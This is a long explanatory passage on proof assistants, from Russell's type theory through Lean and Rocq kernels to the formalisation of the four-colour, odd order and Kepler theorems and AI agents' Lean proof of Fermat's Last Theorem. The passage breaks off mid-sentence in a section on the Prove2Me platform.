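# How far proof assistants can certify AI-controlled systems and AI-written code

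## Proof assistants and the type theory behind them

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step of the proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Agda. Mathematicians use them for formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical argument so that a machine can check it. Formalisation done by an AI is usually called autoformalisation. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formalised mathematics, so that nobody has to formalise everything from the beginning. Engineers use the same programs to prove that software does what it should.

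Proof assistants now interest more people because AI systems write a growing share of new code and neural networks control some physical machines. Tests of such code or networks cover only the cases somebody thought to try, while a proof covers every case that falls under its statement. A machine can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. The logics behind proof assistants descend from type theory, a family of logics in which every expression has a type that limits how it can be combined with others. Bertrand Russell devised the first type theory to eliminate a contradiction.

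### Russell's paradox and *Principia Mathematica*

Gottlob Frege, the German logician who tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic, let every property determine a class, the collection of all things that have the property. In 1902 Russell wrote to him about the property of not being a member of oneself. Let R be the class of all classes with that property, R = {w : w ∉ w}. Then R is a member of R exactly when it is not. (Frege's own system needs a slightly different wording, but the contradiction goes through.)

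The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* (2006) traces Russell's paradox to a theorem of Georg Cantor. Suppose a rule F assigns to each member of a class X some subclass of X. Cantor showed that F always misses at least one subclass, namely A = {x ∈ X : x ∉ F(x)}. If A were F(a) for some a in X, then a would belong to F(a) exactly when it did not. Russell applied this argument to the class of all classes, and the A he obtained was R, the class of all classes that are not members of themselves.

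A single contradiction ruins a logical system, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Frege's logic contains one, so a program that certified proofs in it would certify contradictory claims about the same code, such as that it never crashes and that it sometimes does.

Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published their repair in the three volumes of *Principia Mathematica* (1910, 1912 and 1913). Their system puts individuals at the lowest level, properties of individuals at the next, properties of those properties at the one after that, and so on. A property may apply only to things of a lower type than its own. The expression "w is a member of w" breaks this rule, so it is not a statement at all, even a false one, and nobody can ask whether R belongs to itself. In the preface to volume 1, Whitehead and Russell (1910) stress that "the whole effect of the doctrine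 of types is negative". Types rule out some inferences and add no new ones, so whatever a typed system proves should still hold even if the doctrine is mistaken.

Levels alone would have dealt with R, but Whitehead and Russell also wanted to block paradoxes like "I am lying." Russell blamed these on definitions that refer to a totality to which the thing being defined would belong. His example was the typical Englishman, who has all the properties that most Englishmen have. Most Englishmen do not have all of those properties, so the typical Englishman is untypical. *Principia* therefore sorts properties by order as well as level. A first-order property refers to no totality of properties, a second-order property refers only to the totality of first-order ones, and so on. "Typical" is then second-order, so it is not one of the properties its own definition mentions. This is the ramified theory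 of types, and *Theory of types* (Cocchiarella, 1998) calls its hierarchy two-dimensional because it has both levels and orders.

Ramification blocked the usual development of calculus, which requires every bounded class of real numbers to have a least upper bound that is itself an ordinary real number. The definition of that bound refers to the whole class, so under ramification the bound has a higher order than the numbers it bounds. To recover calculus, Whitehead and Russell postulated the axiom of reducibility: for every property of any order there is an equivalent one of the lowest order that its arguments allow. The mathematician Hermann Weyl later called this "a bold, an almost fantastic axiom". In the 1920s, Leon Chwistek and Frank Ramsey noticed that the axiom also makes ramification pointless. Anyone who accepts reducibility may as well permit the circular definitions from the start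 and keep only the simple hierarchy of individuals, properties, and properties of properties.

*Principia* is notorious for how many pages come before its proof that 1 + 1 = 2. People often point to Volume I, where the chapter on cardinal couples, ∗54, starts on page 376 of the first edition. Proposition ∗54·43 there shows that two one-member classes have no member in common exactly when their union has two members. This is not yet the sum, because the book doesn't define addition until ∗110, which the contents list of Whitehead and Russell (1912), in *Principia mathematica, vol. 2 (of 3)*, puts at pages 75 to 87. The sum is theorem ∗110·643 in that chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* (1996) gives its page as 83, which is the page in the second edition, where the volume was reset; in the first edition it is page 86. A reader of the first edition therefore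 goes through all of Volume I, more than 650 pages, and some 75 pages of Volume II before reaching the definition of addition, and another ten or so before the proof.

These numbers reflect the authors' taste for generality more than the difficulty of the sum. They wanted one definition of addition that would work for infinite as well as finite numbers, for classes of different types, and for classes that overlap. They define the number 1 as the class of all one-member classes, and since no class may mix types, there is a separate 1 and a separate 2 at every level.

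No machine could have checked Principia Mathematica as it stands. Kurt Gödel complained in 1944 that it lacks a precise statement of its own syntax, and called this a step backwards from Frege. Whitehead and Russell say in the preface that the earliest proofs omit no step, while later ones are increasingly compressed, with enough references for a reader to fill the gaps. They also rely on the reader to "see" that a proof for one type can be repeated, symbol for symbol, at every higher type, which is a step outside the system. Volume II opens with a long list of corrections to Volume I. In an appendix to the second edition, Russell claimed to justify mathematical induction without the axiom of reducibility. Gödel found an elementary blunder in one line of the argument, and in 1974 John Myhill proved that no such proof exists. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty line, but it could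 not have established Myhill's result that every such attempt must fail.

### Church's simple types

In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church recast the simple ladder in a form that later proved easy to handle on computers. He started with two basic types, *i* for individuals and *o* for propositions, and built all the others with one rule. If A and B are types, then A → B is the type of functions from A to B. A property of individuals is a function that takes an individual and returns a proposition, so its type is i → o. A property of such properties has type (i → o) → o. The notation λx. M means the function that takes x to M. If N has type A → B and M has type A, then N applied to M, written N M, has type B.

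Russell's paradox in this notation would be the function λx. ¬(x x), "x does not apply to itself". For x x to have a type, x would need a type A that is also the type A → o, but no type is a part of itself. A short computation detects this without using any facts about classes or paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also shows the problem by unfolding definitions. If R is the untyped function, R R unfolds to ¬(R R), then to ¬(¬(R R)), and so on without end. With simple types, every sequence of unfoldings stops.

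Church's theory is the basis of HOL, which Michael Gordon developed in the 1980s, and of its relatives HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. These systems add type variables, which turn Whitehead and Russell's "seeing" into a formal step, so that one proof about lists of any type covers lists of numbers and lists of lists. Church's theory with an axiom of infinity is consistent if and only if a restricted version of Zermelo's set theory is. Mathematicians have worked with the set theory for more than a century and found no contradiction.

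### Propositions as types

The first proof assistant, AUTOMATH, was based on a different interpretation of types. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began it in the late 1960s. In AUTOMATH, a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. Haskell Curry had noticed part of this correspondence in 1934, and William Howard set it out in 1969; de Bruijn found it independently. Universidad EAFIT's *Propositions as Types* (2015) quotes the computer scientist Philip Wadler, who describes the correspondence on three levels: propositions correspond to types, proofs to programs, and simplifying a proof to running a program.

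A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a label to show which. "False" is a type with nothing in it. The proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is therefore a program that swaps the pair, and checking the proof means checking that the program has the type its author claims. Programmers' tools already did that kind of check millions of times a day. The third level is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose a proof establishes a lemma for every x and then uses it only for x = 5. One can simplify the proof by replacing x with 5 throughout the proof of the lemma, which is what a computer does when it runs a function on the input 5.

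Simple types can't express "for all n", so they can't state much mathematics this way. In the 1970s, the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf addressed this with dependent types, which are types that mention values. For example, "list of n numbers" is a dependent type, while "list of numbers" is an ordinary one. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is then a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n), so the type of its output changes with its input. For any a and b, there is also a type of proofs that a equals b.

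Martin-Löf's first version, of 1971, had a type of all types, which was a member of itself. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it, using a subtler argument than Russell's because types are not quite sets. Martin-Löf had identified propositions with types and had also let a proposition quantify over all propositions, including itself, and Girard's result showed that these two ideas are inconsistent together. Martin-Löf gave up the quantification. Thierry Coquand kept it and gave up the identification, so that propositions became one special sort of type among others. Coquand and Gérard Huet called their system the calculus of constructions. It became the calculus of inductive constructions with the later addition of inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural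 number. Rocq uses this logic and Lean uses a close variant, while Agda stays closer to Martin-Löf's. Lean avoids a type of all types by using a hierarchy like Russell's: the type of ordinary types is Type, the type of Type is Type 1, the type of Type 1 is Type 2, and so on without end.

A timeline of the main systems in Wadler's slides for the Lambda Days conference dates Automath to 1970, LCF to 1979, HOL and Coq to 1988, Isabelle to 1993, and Agda to 2005. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013.

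### The kernel

Proofs in these logics are long and tedious to write out, so every practical proof assistant contains a lot of helper code, such as parsers, search procedures, simplifiers and, nowadays, connections to AI models. Nobody could guarantee that all of this code is correct. Robin Milner found a way around this problem with LCF, a proof assistant he built in Edinburgh in the 1970s with Michael Gordon and Christopher Wadsworth.

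LCF has a data type called *thm*, for theorem, and the only functions that can make a new value of this type are the rules of inference. One of them takes the theorems "A implies B" and A and returns the theorem B; if the two inputs do not match, it returns an error. ML, the programming language Milner's group designed for this purpose, has a type checker that prevents any other code from making a *thm*. A bug in a search procedure can therefore stop it from producing a theorem, but cannot make it produce a false one. The few hundred or few thousand lines that implement the rules are the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that determines whether a proof is accepted.

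HOL, HOL Light and Isabelle follow Milner's design directly. Rocq and Lean get the same protection through de Bruijn's approach. Their helper code builds a complete proof as a program, the kernel checks the program's type, and the proof can be saved to a file for an independently written checker to read. In both designs, the kernel rejects an invalid proof whether it came from a human-written search procedure or a language model, unless the kernel has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs do occur.

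Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem one_plus_one : (1 : Nat) + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The part between the first colon and the sign := is the statement, and the proof is rfl, short for reflexivity. The kernel first checks that the statement makes sense, which it does because 1 + 1 and 2 both have type Nat, the natural numbers, so an equation between them is a proposition. The type of rfl is "a = a" for any a. This fits the statement only if 1 + 1 and 2 are the same thing, so the kernel unfolds the definitions. The number 1 is the successor of 0, and addition is defined by two clauses, n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). So 1 + 1 becomes succ(1 + 0), then succ(1), which is 2, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the right side were 3, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

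Comparing Lean's one line with 750 pages of *Principia* is unfair, because Lean has the natural numbers ready-made as an inductive type, while *Principia* builds them out of classes, and the Lean theorem does not cover infinite numbers. It is more useful to compare the reader's work. A reader of *Principia* has to follow the proof, whereas a reader of the Lean file only has to read the statement and know what Nat, + and = mean in it.

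### What a checked proof depends on

A program's specification is a formal account of what the program must do, and a proof of correctness shows only that the program meets it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns the empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof assistant's kernel cannot detect this omission, because the file does not record what the author intended.

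The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the kernel and the definitions in the specification. For a program, it also includes the compiler, which translates the source code that people reason about into machine code, and the hardware that runs that code. For a machine that moves around in the world, a description of the world must be added.

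The trusted base also includes the axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib uses three beyond Lean's built-in rules, including the axiom of choice, and a Lean command lists the axioms on which any given theorem depends. Whitehead and Russell kept a similar record by hand, adding the axiom of choice as an explicit hypothesis to each theorem that needed it. A user can add any axiom, even a false one, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from it. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The support for the standard axioms comes from experience. Whitehead and Russell argued that the grounds for accepting an axiom are always largely inductive, in that it yields what mathematicians already believe and nothing that is probably false, and added that "infallibility is never attainable". This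 doubt is small compared with the others in the trusted base, since a wrong specification is far more likely than a contradiction in set theory.

The de Bruijn factor is the standard measure of the effort a formal proof takes. It is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it formalises, so a ten-page argument that fills forty pages of Lean has a factor of four. De Bruijn found in his AUTOMATH experiments that the ratio stays roughly constant as a textbook goes on. If it had grown with depth, formalising advanced mathematics would have been infeasible. The measure is crude because it counts text rather than hours, and it depends on how terse the informal text is and how much the library already contains.

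Checking a proof is mechanical because the proof already contains every choice, and the kernel only has to compare each step with a fixed list of rules. Finding a proof is harder. Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of even first-order logic, whether a proof exists, so a search that has found nothing may be about to succeed or may run for ever. Certificates separate finding from checking in the same way on a smaller scale. A certificate is a record that an untrusted solver produces along with its answer, and that a small trusted checker can verify. If a solver reports that a number is composite, two factors of that number are a certificate, and one multiplication confirms the answer however the solver found them.

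### Three things a guarantee could be about

A sentence like "the system is provably safe" can refer to quite different theorems when an AI is in control.

A proof about an AI system may concern its code. Every neural network depends on ordinary software that loads it, feeds it inputs, multiplies its matrices and passes on its outputs. That software runs on an operating system, whose core is also called a kernel but is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. A theorem about this code might state that the software never writes outside its own memory, or that a fast matrix routine returns the same result as a simple one. Such statements can be exact because programming languages have exact rules. The same holds for any program that an AI wrote, since the proof concerns the code itself, regardless of its author. However, verifying the code that runs a network does not show that the network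 was trained well.

A theorem about a neural network may concern its input-output behaviour. After training, a network is a fixed function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and the theorem typically has the form "for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a region Y". The region X usually contains far more points than anyone could test, so a proof covers inputs that testing would leave unchecked. Network size is one obstacle to such proofs, and another is that many of the properties people care about have no known formula. For example, nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can formally state, let alone prove, that a network brakes for all of them.

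It may also refer to the closed loop, which is the controller together with the system it steers, where each step's output feeds the next step's input. A learned controller is a neural network whose settings come from training. If s is the state of the whole system at one moment, g(s, f(s)) is its state at the next. The system is safe if s never enters some set of bad states, however long the system runs. The standard proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and that therefore always holds. If no bad state has this property, the system is safe.

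A car that approaches a wall makes a convenient example. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed, and assume that full braking takes at least b off the speed every second. The invariant is v² ≤ 2bd: the car can still stop in the distance it has left. While the car brakes at rate b, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate b, so the quantity 2bd − v² changes at the rate −2bv + 2vb, which is zero; with stronger brakes it grows. If the controller brakes fully whenever v² reaches 2bd, the inequality therefore never fails. And since v² cannot be negative, neither can d, so the car does not go through the wall. (A real controller acts in time steps on noisy measurements, and its invariant needs margins for both.)

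This proof depends on the network outputting "brake" for every input on the boundary v² = 2bd, on the code computing the network correctly, and on a measured value of b. That value may be sound on a dry road but too high on ice, where the car can hit the wall even though the theorem is true and the kernel checked its proof correctly.

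## Three theorems formalised by hand: four colours, odd order and Kepler

A kernel can only check a proof that somebody has written out. Before AI agents took over much of this work in 2026, people wrote formal proofs themselves, and a few of them recorded how much work it took. Their figures measure human labour, so they are now of historical interest. The records also show which parts of a proof are difficult to formalise.

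### The price of a page

De Bruijn's student van Benthem Jutting (1977), in *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System*, translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into AUTOMATH. The book builds the number systems from the natural numbers to the complex numbers and skips very few steps. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, calls the translation a landmark. It showed AUTOMATH could handle substantial mathematics, including Dedekind cuts, a standard way of constructing the real numbers from the rationals.

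In one proof, Landau takes two sentences to say that 1 belongs to a certain set M and that some other numbers do not, because y + 1 > y. The AUTOMATH version takes ten lines, including one for y + 1 > y, another for the conclusion that y + 1 is not at most y, and more for the consequences. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compares the whole book with its formal version. Landau's text takes up 189 kilobytes and the formal version 736, a ratio, called the de Bruijn factor, of 3.9. Long variable names and blank space can distort the ratio, so Wiedijk also compared compressed versions of the two files and got 3.7.

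De Bruijn had thought the factor might be 10 or 20. On his web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, Wiedijk lists eight more texts formalised in newer proof assistants, and five of them have factors between 3.1 and 4.1. The extremes are 8.8 for a page of topology and 0.44 for a page of number theory, whose formal version was shorter than the original. Wiedijk suspects that the factors cluster around four partly because people choose texts that their system can handle.

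In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, Wiedijk used two data points to convert length into time. A project in his department had spent about three person-years on one megabyte of formal text, and contributors to the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, needed about two person-years per megabyte. He used the average, 2.5. A textbook page is about 3 kilobytes and becomes 12 kilobytes of formal text, so formalising a page takes roughly a week and a half. A 400-page textbook would take 12 person-years, and the twelve subjects of an undergraduate mathematics degree would take 140.

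Later estimates were lower. *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, by the cryptographer Bernstein (2025), quotes Thomas Hales, who in 2008 gave the standard figure as a week per page, or $150 a page at an outsourced wage. It also quotes Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison, who wrote in 2014 that an expert could formalise half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. As a beginner in September 2020, Bernstein formalised four pages of definitions, theorems and proofs within two weeks. In 2023 he formalised a 13-page proof in three and a half weeks, or about two days a page.

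The 13-page proof came to 9,951 lines of formal text, but Bernstein generated many of them with a small script. He therefore calls line counts "terribly misleading". He also doubts that the de Bruijn factor means much, since in his own work it depended mostly on how much he copied and pasted. Most projects nevertheless report line counts.

### Four colours

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it contained a mistake that nobody found for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 using a computer. Readers could check the text of their proof but had no comparable way to check the program.

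In 2000, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research set out to prove in Coq, now called Rocq, that part of the code from a simplified version of the proof was correct. He recalls in *Formal Proof* that he showed the code met its specification, but then had to establish that the specification itself was right. The only way to do that was to formalise the rest of the theorem, which he finished in 2005.

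If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one of 633 particular arrangements of regions, called configurations. But each configuration is reducible, which means that one can shrink a map containing it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and adapt the colouring to the original. The smallest map would then need only four colours, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five. The computer mainly checks that the configurations are reducible, which requires about 20 million cases for each of the 137 largest.

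There were too many cases to write out a formal proof for each, so Gonthier used a technique called reflection. He wrote a checking program inside Coq, proved that any configuration for which it returns "true" is reducible, and then had Coq run it on all 633 configurations. Coq's kernel treats each run as a calculation, like reducing 1 + 1 to 2, so the proof for a configuration with 20 million cases is two lines long.

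The computed part was the easiest to formalise and took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians usually reason about maps by looking at drawings, and they rely on the Jordan curve theorem (a closed curve has an inside and an outside). Gonthier replaced the drawings with a combinatorial object called a hypermap, a finite set of points, called darts, with three permutations of them that cancel out when applied in sequence. A hypermap counts as planar if its cycles satisfy a version of Euler's formula, which a computer can check by counting. He also had to find a version of the Jordan curve theorem for hypermaps, which was new as far as he knew.

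Gonthier had by then proved a theorem about hypermaps, but a sceptical reader would have had to get through 5,000 lines of combinatorics to see that it was about maps. So he also proved the ordinary version, whose statement needs only about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. In an earlier summary, *The Four Colour Theorem*, he put the part that a person has to review at 0.2% of the whole, which suggests a total of very roughly 70,000 lines. He told Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, that he "basically" did the proof on his own, though Benjamin Werner contributed ideas, so five years is a rough upper limit on the labour.

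### Odd order

Gonthier next took on a proof that involves no large calculation. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and reverse, like the turns of a Rubik's Cube, and its order is the number of operations in it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every finite group of odd order is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into cyclic pieces whose sizes are prime numbers. When Gonthier suggested formalising the proof, his colleagues at a joint centre of Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria thought he had delusions of grandeur.

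The team finished formalising the odd order theorem in Coq on 20 September 2012, after six years. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and thirteen others, reports more than 150,000 lines of Coq, with about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems. The two books the team mainly followed total about 250 pages, which became 40,000 lines, or four to five lines of Coq for each line of text. Almost 80% of the full formalisation is preliminary material on groups, linear algebra, Galois theory and other topics. The team had to correct or rephrase a few arguments in the books, but getting the libraries right took the most time.

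Libraries take so long partly because a poor choice of definition affects thousands of later lines, and the team reorganised its libraries repeatedly. Textbooks, for example, treat each group as a set with its own operation. If every group had its own type in Coq, a proof that compared two groups would constantly have to convert elements from one type to the other. The team instead represented most groups as subsets of one larger group, with a shared operation. This loses no generality, since any two groups fit inside their product. Some constructions also make sense only under a condition. For instance, one can divide a group G by a subgroup N only if N is "normal" in G, and supplying a proof of this at every mention of the quotient would have been too cumbersome. So the team extended the definition to cover all cases and left the condition to the theorems that need it.

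If a line averages 40 characters, Wiedijk's rate would put the project at about 15 person-years. That is a guess from averages, and fifteen people over six years could have spent a good deal more. (AI agents wrote nearly all of the first Lean version, which Ishida (2026), in *odd-order*, dates to July 2026.)

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with three sets of computer calculations. The referees became strongly convinced that it was essentially correct but could not certify all of it, and the full proof did not appear until 2006. In January 2003 Hales had already announced a project to check everything with proof assistants. He named it Flyspeck, after the initials of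 "formal proof of Kepler".

*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), by Hales, Adams and twenty others, describes the finished project. Most of the proof's text had yet to be formalised in 2008, when the main effort on it began, and the last big computation ended in August 2014. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the paper in 2017, according to the bibliography of *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024). Hales and colleagues give no line count but think the project may have set a record. Five doctoral theses came directly out of it. Wiedijk assumes about two years of formalising per thesis, so the theses alone would account for about ten person-years.

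The formal statement, which avoids limits, is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible next to the first, which leaves Kepler's density.

The proof first reduces this claim about infinitely many balls to one about a few balls around a central one. It gives each nearby ball a weight that falls steadily from 1, if the ball touches the central one, to 0, if its centre is 2.52 from the central ball's centre. The claim to prove is then that the weights add up to at most 12. Any arrangement whose weights added up to more would correspond to a restricted kind of network of points and lines, called a tame graph. Computers then list all the tame graphs and rule them out one at a time.

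Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow checked the list in Isabelle/HOL. They rewrote the original Java program in Isabelle's logic and proved that the new version misses no tame graph. They then ran it through about two billion intermediate and final graphs, producing a list of 18,762. Along the way they found a bug in the Java program that had done no harm in the original proof but caused two graphs to be missing from an early draft of the new proof.

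The remaining calculations rest on hundreds of nonlinear inequalities. Most of them state that, for every point in a box with up to six dimensions, at least one of several functions is negative. A box contains infinitely many points, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Interval arithmetic instead computes with ranges of numbers. Hales and colleagues use the example g(x) = x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Since arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.107, g(x) lies between 1 − 1.107 and 2 − 0.785, roughly −0.11 and 1.22. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that g is positive, because the calculation allows x to be 1 in one term and 2 in the other.

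One remedy is to split the range. For x between 1 and 1.5, the same method gives g between 0.017 and 0.715. For x between 1.5 and 2, it gives 0.39 to 1.02. Both ranges are positive, so g is positive from 1 to 2. But splitting takes much more computation in higher dimensions. Halving a six-dimensional box along every side produces 64 smaller boxes, and some of the inequalities would have needed an enormous number of boxes.

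The project therefore tightened the ranges with calculus. At the midpoint, 1.5, g is about 0.517 and its slope is about 0.693. Its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size between 1 and 2. Since x is never more than 0.5 from the midpoint, g(x) can differ from 0.517 by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5², which is 0.409. So g(x) lies between 0.108 and 0.927, and one evaluation is enough, without splitting the interval. Programs that bound the outputs of neural networks use the same kind of method.

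An untrusted program searched for a good way to split each box, and HOL Light then proved the inequality on each of the more than 23,000 pieces. HOL Light's kernel does not allow reflection, so every addition and multiplication had to be proved as a theorem. The run took about 5,000 processor-hours on 32 cores in Microsoft's cloud. A repeat on different machines at Radboud University took 9,370 hours and gave identical results.

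The project used linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities, to rule out the tame graphs. To make a nonlinear system linear, it replaced each nonlinear quantity with a new variable and dropped most of the known facts about that quantity. For example, if x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2, we can replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. If the weakened system has no solution, neither does the original. For about half of the graphs, the weakened system did have solutions, so the project had to split it into cases.

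Each system without a solution has a short certificate, which is a list of multipliers for its inequalities. For example, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 have no common solution. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, but x ≥ 5 requires 2.42x to be at least 12.1. An outside solver found the multipliers, sometimes imprecisely, and another program adjusted them until the unknowns cancelled exactly. HOL Light then only had to multiply and add, and it checked all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours on one computer.

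Nobody assembled the complete Kepler proof in a single proof assistant. The statement about tame graphs was translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light, where it was taken as an assumption. Hales and colleagues consider this translation their greatest vulnerability to error. A modified version of HOL Light combined the inequalities from the parallel runs, accepting a theorem from another run if a digital fingerprint confirmed that both runs used the same definitions and axioms. These steps are part of the trusted base, but they are far easier to audit than the original programs.

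### Where the time went

Building missing libraries was the most consistent source of work. It took up most of the odd order project, and Gonthier's years on hypermaps also produced something that later users could simply import. Similarly, Bernstein did not formalise the theorems in two of his recent papers. He estimates that the missing background would take a few months for each, compared with a few weeks for papers whose background was already there.

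Gaps in the source are harder to plan for. Wiedijk points out that a textbook may pass over the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines, while Mizar's users had put about four person-years into formalising it and had still not finished. Hales had skipped the proof of one inequality in the book that Flyspeck followed, remarking that it was a computer calculation. That inequality and the hardest estimate in the book take up much of an 84-page appendix, which the project had to write before it could finish. The most significant error the project found was in the original proof of that estimate, and members of the project repaired it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). They also corrected hundreds of small errors. Since they formalised the rewritten proof, their work does not establish that the 1998 version was correct.

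Calculation took less human time than one might expect when the proof assistant could run a verified program, as Coq did for the four-colour theorem. It took more in Flyspeck, where all five theses dealt with the computed parts. Much of that effort went into making exact arithmetic fast enough in a logic that had no quick way to do it. Processor time mattered little, since 5,000 processor-hours fit into less than a week.

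The length of a theorem's statement had little to do with how much work it took to prove. All three statements are short, and mathematicians already agreed on what they meant. This made the projects easier than most software verification, where people often have to work out the specification as they go. Even so, Gonthier took extra care to write a statement that outsiders could read, and the Flyspeck team proved a separate theorem to show that its definitions of terms such as π, square roots and distance matched the usual ones.

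### The list of 100 theorems

Few mathematicians took up formalisation in these years. Wiedijk, in *The QED manifesto revisited*, blamed the lack of a compelling use for finished formal proofs and their resemblance to program code. He tracked progress against someone else's 1999 list of 100 well-known theorems. By March 2007, people had formalised 77 of them in at least one proof assistant.

As of 1 November 2026, all the theorems on Wiedijk's list *Formalizing 100 Theorems* had been formalised. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote some of the recent entries, including a HOL Light proof that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. Completing the list is a limited measure of progress, because Wiedijk himself considers it rather arbitrary and most of its theorems elementary. The list includes Fermat's Last Theorem, but the odd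 order theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups appear only in his appendix of theorems that people have complained are missing.

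## Two theorems formalised by AI agents: Fermat and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry on Wiedijk's list to get a formal proof. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on decades of earlier research. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof that dozens of its Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October the company Axiom Math released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups that is more than three times as long. By comparison, fifteen people took six years to formalise the odd order theorem, in about 150,000 lines.

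### Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024, on a grant that runs to September 2029. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says the project aims by then to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard recalls that he and his colleagues spent most of 2025 on one fact from the 1960s, that a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed it, but he wanted some of the central objects of the proof in Mathlib.

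Claude's agents followed the older route of the 1990s and assumed nothing beyond Lean's usual axioms. The proof only needs to cover prime exponents p of at least 5, since earlier arguments cover 3 and 4. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, then a, b and c define the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles's argument shows that this curve is modular, which means that a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime. Kenneth Ribet proved that there must then be a modular form of a particularly simple kind, called level 2, provided the curve meets a condition that is guaranteed by a theorem of Barry Mazur. But there are no suitable forms of level 2, so a, b and c cannot exist. The agents proved each of these theorems only in the special case that the argument needs.

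The only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"). The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's statements, and proved them. This took about six billion output tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates their cost at $300,000, using the public rate for a comparable model, and compares this with Buzzard's grant of £1 million. The comparison is rough because it leaves out input tokens and salaries, and because Anthropic pays less than the public rate for its own computing.

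### Why the first attempts failed

Claude's first attempts at Fermat made some early progress but then failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. According to DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, they also duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, an open formalisation platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with his group at Columbia.

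*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard for many agents to share one set of files. The agents' edits interfere with each other, and whenever an agent changes a file, Lean recompiles everything that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed and every statement is the same.

Prove2Me therefore keeps statements and proofs in separate files, and nobody can edit a statement after posting it. A proof may import any statement on the platform, including one that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a conditional proof a proof-sketch. Their example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019: if you pick more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them has √n or more neighbours among the corners you picked. The sketch imports three main lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that one can calculate from a matrix:

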